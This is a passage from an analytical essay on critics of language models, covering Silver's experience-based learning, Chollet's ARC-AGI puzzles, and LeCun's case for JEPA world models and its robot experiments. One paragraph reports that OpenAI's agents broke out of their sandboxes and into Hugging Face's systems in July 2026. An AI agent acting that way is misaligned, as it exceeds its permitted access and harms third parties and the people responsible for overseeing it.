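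Silver has since become more critical of language models. WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* reports that he thinks the attempt to reach superintelligence through them will fail. He called human data "a kind of fossil fuel", a wonderful shortcut that will run out, and compared learning from experience to a renewable fuel. He imagines releasing a language model in a society that believes the earth is flat. He says the model would retain this error, however much it improved its own code, unless it could interact with the world.

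That is probably right about a model that can only read, but a language-model agent could also analyse sunset times in different cities or ask someone to measure shadows. The thought experiment shows that a system needs access to evidence, but not that a system which began with human text would ignore the evidence once it had it.

His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is a bet on the stronger claim. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia, which invested in the company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it wants to build a "superlearner" that uses no pretraining or imitation and discovers everything from basic movement to new science through its own experience. It would do this "in a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulation. If so, the simulation will have to be rich enough that what the system learns there is useful outside it. The company also has to solve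 the problem that defeated Karpathy's early web agent, which was how to earn a first reward by acting at random.

Silver told WIRED that he left Google DeepMind because this approach needed its own lab, rather than a small part of one devoted to language models. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round to date. Four of the six new cofounders are former DeepMind colleagues. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new RL algorithms, so the company may also try to automate part of its own research. Silver has not said when he expects any of this to work.

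### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet has done more than the others to turn his objection into a test. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which he published in 2019 while at Google, defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the new tasks are. By this standard, Sutskever's second student is more intelligent than the first even if they get the same score.

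He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure this. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an easy puzzle, the first grid of each pair might contain several blue shapes, and the second the same shapes with the largest turned red. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and has to get every square right. Because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, memorising old answers doesn't help much.

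For years language models were very bad at Chollet's ARC puzzles. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of the first set. That December, a version of o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model, scored 75.7%. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough, though not AGI. He thought o3 was searching through many possible chains of reasoning for one that worked. This was close to the method he had long argued for, in which a neural network guides a search for a program that solves the problem, instead of producing an answer directly from stored patterns. In 2025 he shortened his own timeline for AGI from about ten years to about five.

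The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

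OpenAI says that Astra has saturated the benchmark, because it also scored 99.9% on the same day. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it sees and remembers. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which isn't tailored to any company's model. For the 99.9%, the foundation used a second harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Only the lower score is comparable with those of March and July. The higher one suggests that much of what Astra lacked on the standard harness was a good way to keep track of a long game, which software outside the weights could supply.

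These results count against the claim that systems built on language models could never solve unfamiliar puzzles. They count less clearly against Chollet, because the models that succeeded work differently from the ones he criticised. The newer models reason at length before they answer, and the labs have trained them by RL to do it well. But the labs added this reasoning to language models and didn't have to start again, which is roughly how Karpathy expects progress to happen. That makes Chollet's argument for a new method look more like a reason to extend the existing one.

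It is harder to say whether the models have become more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because a score doesn't show how much preparation went into it. The foundation keeps its test puzzles private, but labs can practise on thousands of similar ones, much as Sutskever's first student would. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the grid puzzles in the first ARC set, but only 0.37% on the games in ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out. A person who found the puzzles that easy would not have done so badly at the games.

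On the other hand, the labs went from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. If they can close each new gap that quickly, poor generalisation may delay them less than the critics expect, at least on tasks that a computer can score. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that test, the first scores on the next version of ARC, before any lab has had time to practise on it, will be more useful evidence than another record on the current version.

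## Why did LeCun leave Meta, and what is his case against language models?

LeCun thinks AI's biggest weakness is in the physical world, where machines still fail at things a child or a cat does easily. He argued this for years at Meta while the company spent heavily on language models, and he left when it committed to them even further.

### The exit from Meta

Meta released its Llama 4 language models in April 2025, and they disappointed many developers. The company then paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. According to Fortune (2025), LeCun then reported to Wang, who was 16 when LeCun founded Meta's research laboratory. The Decoder cites reports that LeCun struggled to get money for basic research, and says Meta also tightened its control over what its researchers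 could publish.

LeCun confirmed that he was leaving Meta in a Facebook post on 19 November 2025, quoted by Channels TV (2025). He presented his new company as a continuation of research he had done for several years, thanked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and said Meta would be a partner. But he later told the Financial Times that Meta's published test results for Llama 4 were misleading, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

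LeCun has a company to promote, which gives him a reason to criticise Meta's strategy, but his objections predate his quarrel with Meta. In slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) wrote that language models have no common sense, have no memory and can't plan their answers.

LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, and Alex LeBrun is its chief executive. Meta did not invest, according to Fortune (2025). The company was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion in March, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, so together they got about 23% of it (1.03/4.53). A start-up's first large investment is usually called a seed round, but this one was so big that those involved called it a "coconut"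 round, LeCun told Knees and Holtermann (2026) in *The entire industry is digging the same trench*.

### How much does a four-year-old see?

LeCun told an audience at the VivaTech conference that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. But he doesn't think they will reach human-level intelligence, and one of his best-known arguments compares the data they learn from with what a child sees.

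In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, which HackerNoon reproduces, LeCun said that a typical model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Someone reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that 10¹⁵ bytes of visual information had reached the child's brain in that time, 50 times as much data as the model gets.

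He has since changed both numbers. Training sets have grown to about 10¹⁴ bytes. For vision, he now assumes that each eye has about a million optic-nerve fibres carrying one byte per second each, a calculation that appears in Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. (Gamble's firm is an investor in AMI Labs.) Two eyes then supply 2 megabytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

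The child's estimated data advantage over language models has therefore shrunk from a factor of 50 to almost nothing. This is partly because training sets have grown, but mostly because the estimate for vision is lower. The 2024 estimate implied about 17 megabytes per second, almost nine times the current one. Because the result depends so heavily on how much data each nerve fibre is assumed to carry, the calculation can't establish that children get more data than language models.

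A weaker version of the argument still holds. If a child and a language model take in roughly the same number of bytes, but only the child learns to pour a drink or catch a ball, the kind of data presumably matters.

Even so, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's count, staring at a blank wall for two seconds supplies 4 million bytes, as much as six or seven novels. Most of what the eye takes in barely changes from one moment to the next, whereas people write things down because they seem worth knowing. People born blind grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else without any visual data. But they do touch things and move around, which may matter more than the number of bytes.

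LeCun responded to the point about repetition in a 2024 post, saying that a system needs repetition to learn by predicting one part of its data from another, because it can't predict anything if the parts are unrelated. That is true, and it means a child can find patterns in what they see, but it doesn't follow that a thousand times more bytes contain a thousand times more patterns.

Text has also turned out to contain more about the physical world than LeCun expected. In January 2022 he told Fridman that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, and that this was so obvious no text would mention it. He said even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By 2023 language models were correctly answering what would happen to the object. They had probably learned this from many descriptions of things resting on or moving with other things, even if few people had written down that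 exact fact.

LeCun's more recent examples concern physical action, which is still much harder for AI than answering questions about objects. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes him as saying that robots can't do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

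### Why not train on video?

An obvious response to the data argument is to train on video as well, and the labs already train their models on images and other kinds of data. LeCun objects that the method that works for text fails when a model has to predict what it will see.

A language model can give every possible next token a probability because there are only about 100,000 of them. This doesn't work for images, because even a 64-by-64 grey image with 256 possible shades per pixel has 256^4096 possible versions, a number with almost 10,000 digits. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google's parent company, LeCun said that computing useful probabilities over all possible video frames is mathematically intractable. Many researchers have tried cutting video into small squares and treating each one like a word, but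 he says this "doesn't work that well". He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before simple prediction succeeded with text, and that success surprised him.

His solution is to have the system ignore what it can't predict. He points to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to the amount of it. The law can be applied without knowing the position and speed of every molecule, which nobody could measure. He also gives the example of planets, which sometimes appear from Earth to move backwards across the sky. This made their paths hard to predict, but the backward motion became easy to explain once astronomers described Earth and the other planets as going around the Sun.

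LeCun wants AI to find such descriptions for itself. His design, JEPA, turns what it observes into an abstract representation and predicts within that representation. He also wants several levels of abstraction, with lower levels predicting details a short time ahead and higher levels predicting general outcomes further ahead. For example, a person planning a trip to Paris thinks about flights first and only later about which foot to put on the stairs.

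His mathematical point doesn't rule out other approaches, though. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts with random noise and repeatedly changes it to look more like real data. It can produce one plausible picture without calculating the probability of every other picture. LeCun would presumably object that a plausible video of a falling glass can still wrongly predict where the pieces will land, and that the model wastes computation on reflections in the glass.

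Leaving out details is also risky, because a system may be unable to predict which ones will matter. A hairline crack in a glass matters little until someone pours boiling water into it. LeCun's design has to learn to keep details like the crack and discard those like reflections on the glass.

It is also unclear how different this is from what language models do. They have to output exact tokens, but the long lists of numbers they compute between input and output may represent something much more abstract. LeCun's argument about predicting details is about what models are trained to do, so it doesn't show what they learn internally.

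### What LeCun means by planning

LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs to be able to imagine doing something and predict what would happen. A world model, as he uses the term, takes the state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. The system can then plan by specifying the state it wants and searching for a sequence of actions that, according to the model, would lead there. If sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action and f is the world model, then:

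sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The planner chooses a₁ to aₙ so that the last predicted state is as close as possible to the goal. It can do this in a situation it has never met, as long as f still predicts well there. By contrast, LeCun says a "pure" language model produces one token after another without searching, so its developers have to train it for every kind of situation. They pay experts to write good answers to common questions, but they can't prepare it for every unusual one, and a system that seemed very clever can fail badly on those.

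LeCun acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and have another network choose the best, but he calls this "a very primitive form" of search. The number of possibilities grows too fast for it. In the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, 10 cities allow 181,440 routes and 20 allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon ran into this difficulty in the 1950s with their program, the General Problem Solver.

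LeCun thinks the search for a plan should take place in a continuous abstract space instead of in words. For example, a planner can move a robot arm slightly further left and, if the predicted result improves, move it further still. It can calculate which direction to adjust the plan without trying every option. A system that plans in text has to try each option, because there is nothing halfway between the words "left" and "right".

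This approach has a weakness similar to the one Karpathy described in AI judges. A planner looks for actions that the world model predicts will succeed, including actions for which that prediction is wrong. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find one of these. LeCun wants future systems to estimate how reliable their own predictions are, which would help if those estimates were accurate.

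### Can language models plan?

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati's 2024 study, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target, moving one block at a time. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the puzzles. The researchers then replaced the words for the actions and objects with unrelated ones but kept the rules the same. A solver that worked out what each action does would do just as well on this version. No ordinary language model solved even 5% of these disguised puzzles.

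That supports LeCun, but the study also tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the normal puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only 23.6% of problems whose solutions took at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program solved every puzzle in the standard sets almost instantly.

Models improved quickly after that. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 was competitive with a strong conventional planner on standard problems. GPT-5 still did worse when the words in the problems were disguised, but its results dropped less than those of earlier models.

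Anthropic's researchers found a different kind of planning in a model that hadn't written out any reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal activity associated with "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line, and the model then used that word as the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It had apparently chosen the rhyme first and written the line to fit. The plan covered only a few words, and Anthropic was studying its own product, but the researchers did change the plan and observe the effect.

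LeCun responds to results from reasoning models by saying that those systems are no longer pure language models. That description is fair, although a model like o1 doesn't quite work by generating answers and picking the best. It writes a single long chain of reasoning, in which it can go back and correct mistakes. He also concedes a lot with this reply, because the labs built these systems by extending language models, as they did with the systems that solved Chollet's puzzles.

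According to Capacity, LeCun told Axios in 2026 that AI was "still not very good at reasoning". In Seoul in October, he granted that language models do very well at coding and mathematics, but said this was because those subjects involve predictable sequences. But a proof that nobody has found before doesn't seem predictable. Karpathy's explanation, that labs can train models on whatever a computer can check, seems better.

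In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that OpenAI had badly designed its sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. He may be right about who was at fault. But breaking into another company takes many steps, each depending on what the last one achieved, and agents that couldn't plan at all would be unlikely to manage it.

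Perhaps these agents didn't need to predict much, because a software agent can try a command, read the error and try something else, often with almost no harm done. A robot carrying a tray of glasses would break them if it learned that way. LeCun's premise could therefore be right about how these agents work and still not matter much for office work on a computer, except where a mistake can't be undone.

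### Is there a model of the world inside?

Researchers have also tested directly whether a network trained to predict sequences builds a model of what produced them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on about 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

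The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity to represent a disc as the other colour. The network's predictions usually changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. The network had built a model of the board and was using it to predict moves.

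Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* in 2024. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, and the models learned to give legal turns almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the models' directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over others. When the researchers forced occasional detours, models trained on normal routes often failed to find another way, which a driver with a good map could have done. A model trained on random journeys did better, presumably because it had seen many more routes between places.

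Both experiments used small networks trained on one narrow subject, so neither measures how well a commercial model of 2026 understands the world. They do suggest that a network can form an internal model of its subject just by learning to predict the next item in a sequence, and that this internal model can be inaccurate even when the predictions are good. The Othello result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's strongest statements, that such systems only learn which words follow which. The taxi result supports his more modest complaint that they can fail badly when something unusual happens.

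The taxi models' trouble with detours may come as much from their training data as from their design. If so, labs could reduce similar trouble in language models by training them on more unusual situations and on the results of the models' own actions, as they already do with coding agents. LeCun would answer that the physical world has too many unusual situations for this to work.

### How have his predictions held up?

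LeCun has been fairly consistent about the method but less so about the date. The table lists predictions he has made in interviews, posts and talks since 2022.

| When | What he predicted | Dates implied | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Text alone would never teach a model that an object moves with the table it is on | Never | Wrong by 2023 |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI would take at least a decade, probably much more | 2034 or later | Undecided |
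| October 2024 | Human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and could take much longer | Around 2030 to 2034, or much later | Undecided |
| January 2025 | The current kind of language model would last only another three to five years as the central part of AI systems | 2028 to 2030 | Undecided, but such models are still central |
| Early 2026 | Human-level AI wouldn't arrive the next year or the year after | Later than 2028 | Undecided |
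| April 2026 | Within five years, researchers might at best be on a good path | Later than 2031 | Undecided |

The March 2024 figure comes from LeCun's interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By October he sounded more optimistic, and said he and Sam Altman didn't really disagree, since Altman had written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days is a little over eight years. But LeCun added that AI almost always takes longer than people expect. The early 2026 prediction comes from an interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he said human-level AI will come but needs enormous conceptual advances.

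His dates are therefore not much later than those of some people who run frontier labs. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said human-level AGI was five to ten years away, Fortune reported.

LeCun's January 2025 prediction is his riskiest, because it has a deadline and concerns language models themselves. He told a panel at Davos that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them, at least as the central component of an AI system. Almost two years later, the leading agents still rely on them, and companies have found many more uses for them. He has until January 2030, so it is too early to call him wrong, but he would need to say what counts as a central component. He could reasonably claim to have been right if a future robot used a JEPA model to plan its movements and a language model to take orders. But if an office agent of 2030 is a language model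 with better memory and more search, the forecast would be wrong even if the agent were called something else.

Nothing LeCun said in September or October 2026 suggests that recent progress has changed his mind. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he said language models were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In October, he gave the Seoul audience the examples of the robot and the self-driving car.

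## What have world models shown so far?

LeCun claims that world models are the way to human-level AI, and researchers have begun to test that claim. He could be right about the limits of language models even if world models failed. His June 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a design for machines that could reason, plan, and learn as efficiently as people and animals. The main experiments since then have covered only parts of that design.

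### The 2022 design

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup across a table. In LeCun's design, a perception module estimates the current state from the camera image, such as where the cup and the gripper are. An actor proposes sequences of movements, and a world model predicts the result of each. A cost module then scores the predicted results. If a sequence would end with the cup on the floor, it gets a high cost and the actor searches for a better one.

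*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) divides the cost module into an intrinsic cost and a critic. The intrinsic cost represents basic needs, such as avoiding pain or hunger, and doesn't change with training. The critic learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, every module should be differentiable. The system can then calculate how a small change to a module's input would affect the result, and work backwards from a high cost to the movements that caused it.

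Sutton's four-part design is similar, with a value function in place of the critic. The main difference is that Sutton wants a system to learn from its own experience, while LeCun wants it to learn most of what it knows by watching. In slides from April 2022, LeCun (2022) compared the sources of learning to a cake. He called reinforcement learning the cherry, because it provides only a few bits of information now and then, and labels supplied by people the icing, at 10 to 10,000 bits per example. The cake itself was learning to predict one part of the input from another, which he estimated provides millions of bits per example for video.

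### How JEPA learns

JEPA is LeCun's method for training the world model. It uses two networks. The encoder turns an input, such as a video frame, into a representation, which is a list of numbers. The predictor takes the representation of what is visible and estimates the representation of something hidden or still to come. If x is the visible part, y the hidden part, E the encoder and P the predictor, a typical training error is:

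‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here *a* is any extra information the predictor needs, such as which part of the video is hidden or how the robot is about to move. The formula does not require the model to produce a picture.

This freedom causes a problem that models of text and pixels don't have. A language model has to match the word that actually came next, and a video generator has to match real frames. JEPA's target, E(y), comes from a network that is also being trained, so training can reduce the error by making the target easier to predict. In the extreme case, the encoder outputs the same numbers c for every input, and the predictor also outputs c. The error is then ‖c − c‖² = 0, even though the model can't tell a cup from a wall. Researchers call this collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes partial collapse, in which the representations still vary but only in a few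 ways.

Many earlier JEPA models avoided collapse by keeping two copies of the encoder. Training adjusts one copy, and the other, which produces the targets, is a slow-moving running average of the first copy's weights. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues note in *LeWorldModel* (2026) that researchers have only a limited understanding of why.

LeJEPA replaces the second copy with a penalty called SIGReg. It pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects it onto random lines and checks whether the values along each line follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder fails at once, because all its outputs land on the same point. The training objective in LeWorldModel, which uses the same penalty, is:

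prediction error + λ × SIGReg

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under certain assumptions, the bell-shaped cloud is the best arrangement when nobody knows in advance which tasks the representations will be used for. They also trained more than 60 network designs with the penalty. A simple classifier using the output of one large frozen encoder correctly identified 79% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test.

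That improves how reliably JEPA trains more than it improves what JEPA can do. On eight other sets of images, one LeJEPA model averaged 79.5% when the classifier could use all the labels. I-JEPA, an older model twice as large and trained for three times as many passes through the data, averaged 78.5%, and an improved version of I-JEPA averaged 80.7%. These tests all measured image recognition, so they don't show whether the model can predict the effects of an action.

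### Moving a cup by prediction

Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, tested JEPA on real robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict representations of the hidden parts. This stage did not teach the model how a robot's actions change what the camera sees.

They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The data included the arm's position in each frame, so the predictor could learn how a movement changes the next frame's representation. The researchers didn't include information about which task the arm was being used for or whether it succeeded.

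To have the arm move a cup, they gave the system a photograph of the result they wanted. It then chose each movement as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal photograph into representations.
2. The planner generates hundreds of random candidate movements.
3. The predictor estimates the representation that would follow each one.
4. The planner keeps the candidates that come closest to the goal, generates similar ones and repeats the comparison several times.
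5. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

Planning again after every movement makes small errors less serious. In one example, the movement the model rated best went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have. The arm could cover the rest with its next movement.

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with two other systems. Octo is a robot policy, a model trained on recordings of robots to output movements directly. Nvidia's Cosmos generates video, and the researchers used it to predict the result of each candidate movement in the same kind of planning loop. They tested V-JEPA 2 and Octo in two labs that didn't appear in the robot training data, and Cosmos in one of them.

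| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2, same lab as Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

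Each figure comes from only 10 trials per lab. V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed a cup in 16 of 20 trials and Octo in 3, a gap too large to be luck. Smaller differences mean little. For example, V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, although the longer task includes a grasp.

The comparison with Octo supports LeCun's cake analogy. V-JEPA 2 trained on 62 hours of robot recordings, about 23,000 in all. Octo had trained on more than a million, and the researchers then trained it further on the whole dataset from which those 62 hours came. V-JEPA 2 seems to have learned much of what it needed from ordinary video, which Octo's training didn't include.

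Cosmos is a better test of whether generating video is wasteful. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose one movement, using 10 rounds of 80 candidates, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds using 10 rounds of 800. Cosmos therefore spent 0.3 seconds on each candidate, 150 times as long as V-JEPA 2's 0.002 seconds. A pick-and-place attempt takes up to 18 movements, for which Cosmos would need more than an hour and V-JEPA 2 just under five minutes, which is still slow for moving a cup.

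Meta's researchers adapted both rival systems themselves, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before. Cosmos's developers might have got better results from it. The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2 by manually trying several camera positions until they found one that worked for all the tasks.

### How far ahead can it plan?

In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one movement ahead, and each movement could shift the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres. People supplied the rest of the plan by giving V-JEPA 2 three photographs for each pick-and-place task: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the finished result. The system made 4 movements towards matching the first photograph, 10 towards the second and 4 towards the third.

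Without those intermediate photographs, a planner that considers only the next movement would have no basis for choosing its first one, because the cup can't get closer to its destination until the gripper reaches it.

Assran and colleagues give two reasons why longer plans are hard. The predictor builds each prediction on its previous ones, so errors accumulate, and the number of possible movement sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. LeCun raises the same two objections to language models. The robot corrects itself using a new camera image after every movement, but a coding agent does much the same with error messages.

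V-JEPA 2 implements only some of the 2022 design. It has perception, a world model, a simple cost (the distance to the goal photograph) and a search that serves as the actor. It has no critic to predict whether a movement that looks unpromising will help later, and no configurator to choose the next sub-goal. These two missing parts would matter most for a long task.

### A smaller model, trained all at once

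LeWorldModel is a much smaller system, with 15 million parameters, that trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Its encoder and predictor learn together from raw images, and SIGReg prevents collapse. Maes and colleagues, again including LeCun, tested it in simulation. It succeeded 96% of the time at Push-T, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into position. The success rate was 92% for DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image encoder, and 78% for PLDM, an earlier model that also trains its encoder and predictor together.

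Both rivals are JEPA models too, so the result shows progress within LeCun's approach but not an advantage over others. LeWorldModel also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, finishing in under a second. But DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm, and both rivals did better at the easiest task, steering a dot from one room to another. The researchers suspect that forcing the representations into a high-dimensional cloud is a poor fit for such a simple world.

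One of their experiments supports LeCun's view that models shouldn't predict pixels. When they also trained LeWorldModel to reconstruct the image, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. Scores varied by several points between training runs, but there was no sign that reconstruction helped.

Another experiment is less favourable to his case for planning in a continuous space. LeWorldModel's usual planner searches by random sampling instead of calculating how to improve a plan. It generates 300 random sequences, keeps the best 30, generates new ones around them and repeats this up to 30 times, for as many as 9,000 simulated sequences per plan. When Maes and colleagues replaced it with three planners that calculate the direction of improvement, the best succeeded 84% of the time. V-JEPA 2 also relied on random sampling, though its developers suggest trying the other method in future.

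The researchers also trained probes, like those in the Othello experiment, to test which physical details the model's representations keep. In the cube task, the probe recovered the cube's position almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999 between its answers and the truth. For the cube's angle, the correlation was only 0.16, and results for the other two models were also poor. Missing the angle may not matter for moving a cube, but a robot would need it to put a key in a lock.

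In a test borrowed from research on infants, LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly appeared somewhere else, but didn't rise significantly when an object changed colour. The model had therefore learned something about how objects move, at least in these small worlds.

LeWorldModel's plans covered only 25 time steps, and in most tests the goal was the state 25 steps after the starting point in the same recording. Maes and colleagues think longer tasks will need a hierarchy of world models. LeCun has wanted several levels of prediction from the start, but neither LeWorldModel nor V-JEPA 2 has them.

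### The rival approaches

Many other researchers work on world models, and most of the best-known systems generate pictures. Google DeepMind's Genie generates a world that a user can move around in, and other systems imitate existing games such as Minecraft. Their developers can use these simulated worlds to train agents by trial and error without breaking anything.

World Labs, founded by the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, announced a model of this type, Atlas, in September 2026. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the company trained the model from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. Atlas can generate up to a minute of video while the user controls the camera, and can reconstruct a real scene from as little as one photograph. World Labs reports that Atlas improves with more computing power and expects this to continue. The company also wants its world models to help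 robots plan.

No known test compares Genie or Atlas with V-JEPA 2 at controlling a robot. A convincing video isn't necessarily accurate enough to guide a gripper. But a company that wants a simulator for robots needs pictures, which JEPA doesn't provide, so each approach may be better for different jobs.

Robot policies are the more direct competition. Some developers take a model trained on language and images and train it further to output movements. People can then give it instructions in words, while V-JEPA 2 needs a photograph of the goal. V-JEPA 2's clear win over Octo is the best available evidence for LeCun's approach, but Octo dates from 2024 and the study didn't include any newer policy.

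One benchmark uses 100 hours of cooking videos to test how well models predict a cook's next action one second before it starts. V-JEPA 2, which has about 1 billion parameters, included the right action in its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. PlausiVL, which is built on a language model and has 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2 became less accurate when it had to predict further ahead.

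Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos. The combined system scored 84% on PerceptionTest, a benchmark of video understanding, and outperformed other models of its size. This result is good evidence that a network learns something useful from video. However, someone who expects labs to keep extending language models would also predict this kind of hybrid.

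LeCun's comparison with children doesn't yet favour his models. The million hours of video used for training is more than 60 times the 16,000 hours that he says a four-year-old has been awake, yet the child can clear a table. Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million raised the average score on six recognition tests by only one percentage point, so the models may need something other than more video of the same kind.

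### What AMI Labs has produced

V-JEPA 2 was Meta's work. AMI Labs had neither a product nor a research result of its own when it announced its funding in March 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA in December 2025. It applies the method to images and language together. With 1.6 billion parameters, it reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images. LeMagIT didn't consider that impressive in itself, but noted that VL-JEPA needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, the steps that turn its representations into text.

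LeWorldModel also appeared in March, but it lists no connection with AMI Labs, and LeCun gave New York University as his affiliation. In September, AMI Labs' vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, who had helped lead V-JEPA 2, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. AMI Labs may have results that it hasn't published.

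Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reported that the company's chief executive, LeBrun, had warned that it would start with fundamental research and couldn't release a product in three months. AMI Labs has reportedly allowed itself three to five years for products, which would mean 2029 to 2031. That is compatible with LeCun's slower timeline for human-level AI, since a company can sell useful factory software long before such AI exists.

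### What would count for or against LeCun?

The experiments so far show that a model can learn from video without generating video, and that a robot can use such a model for short manipulation tasks in an unfamiliar lab. They don't include abstract reasoning or a long task that the system broke into steps by itself. LeCun's claim covers much more than robots, so these gaps matter at least as much as the success rates.

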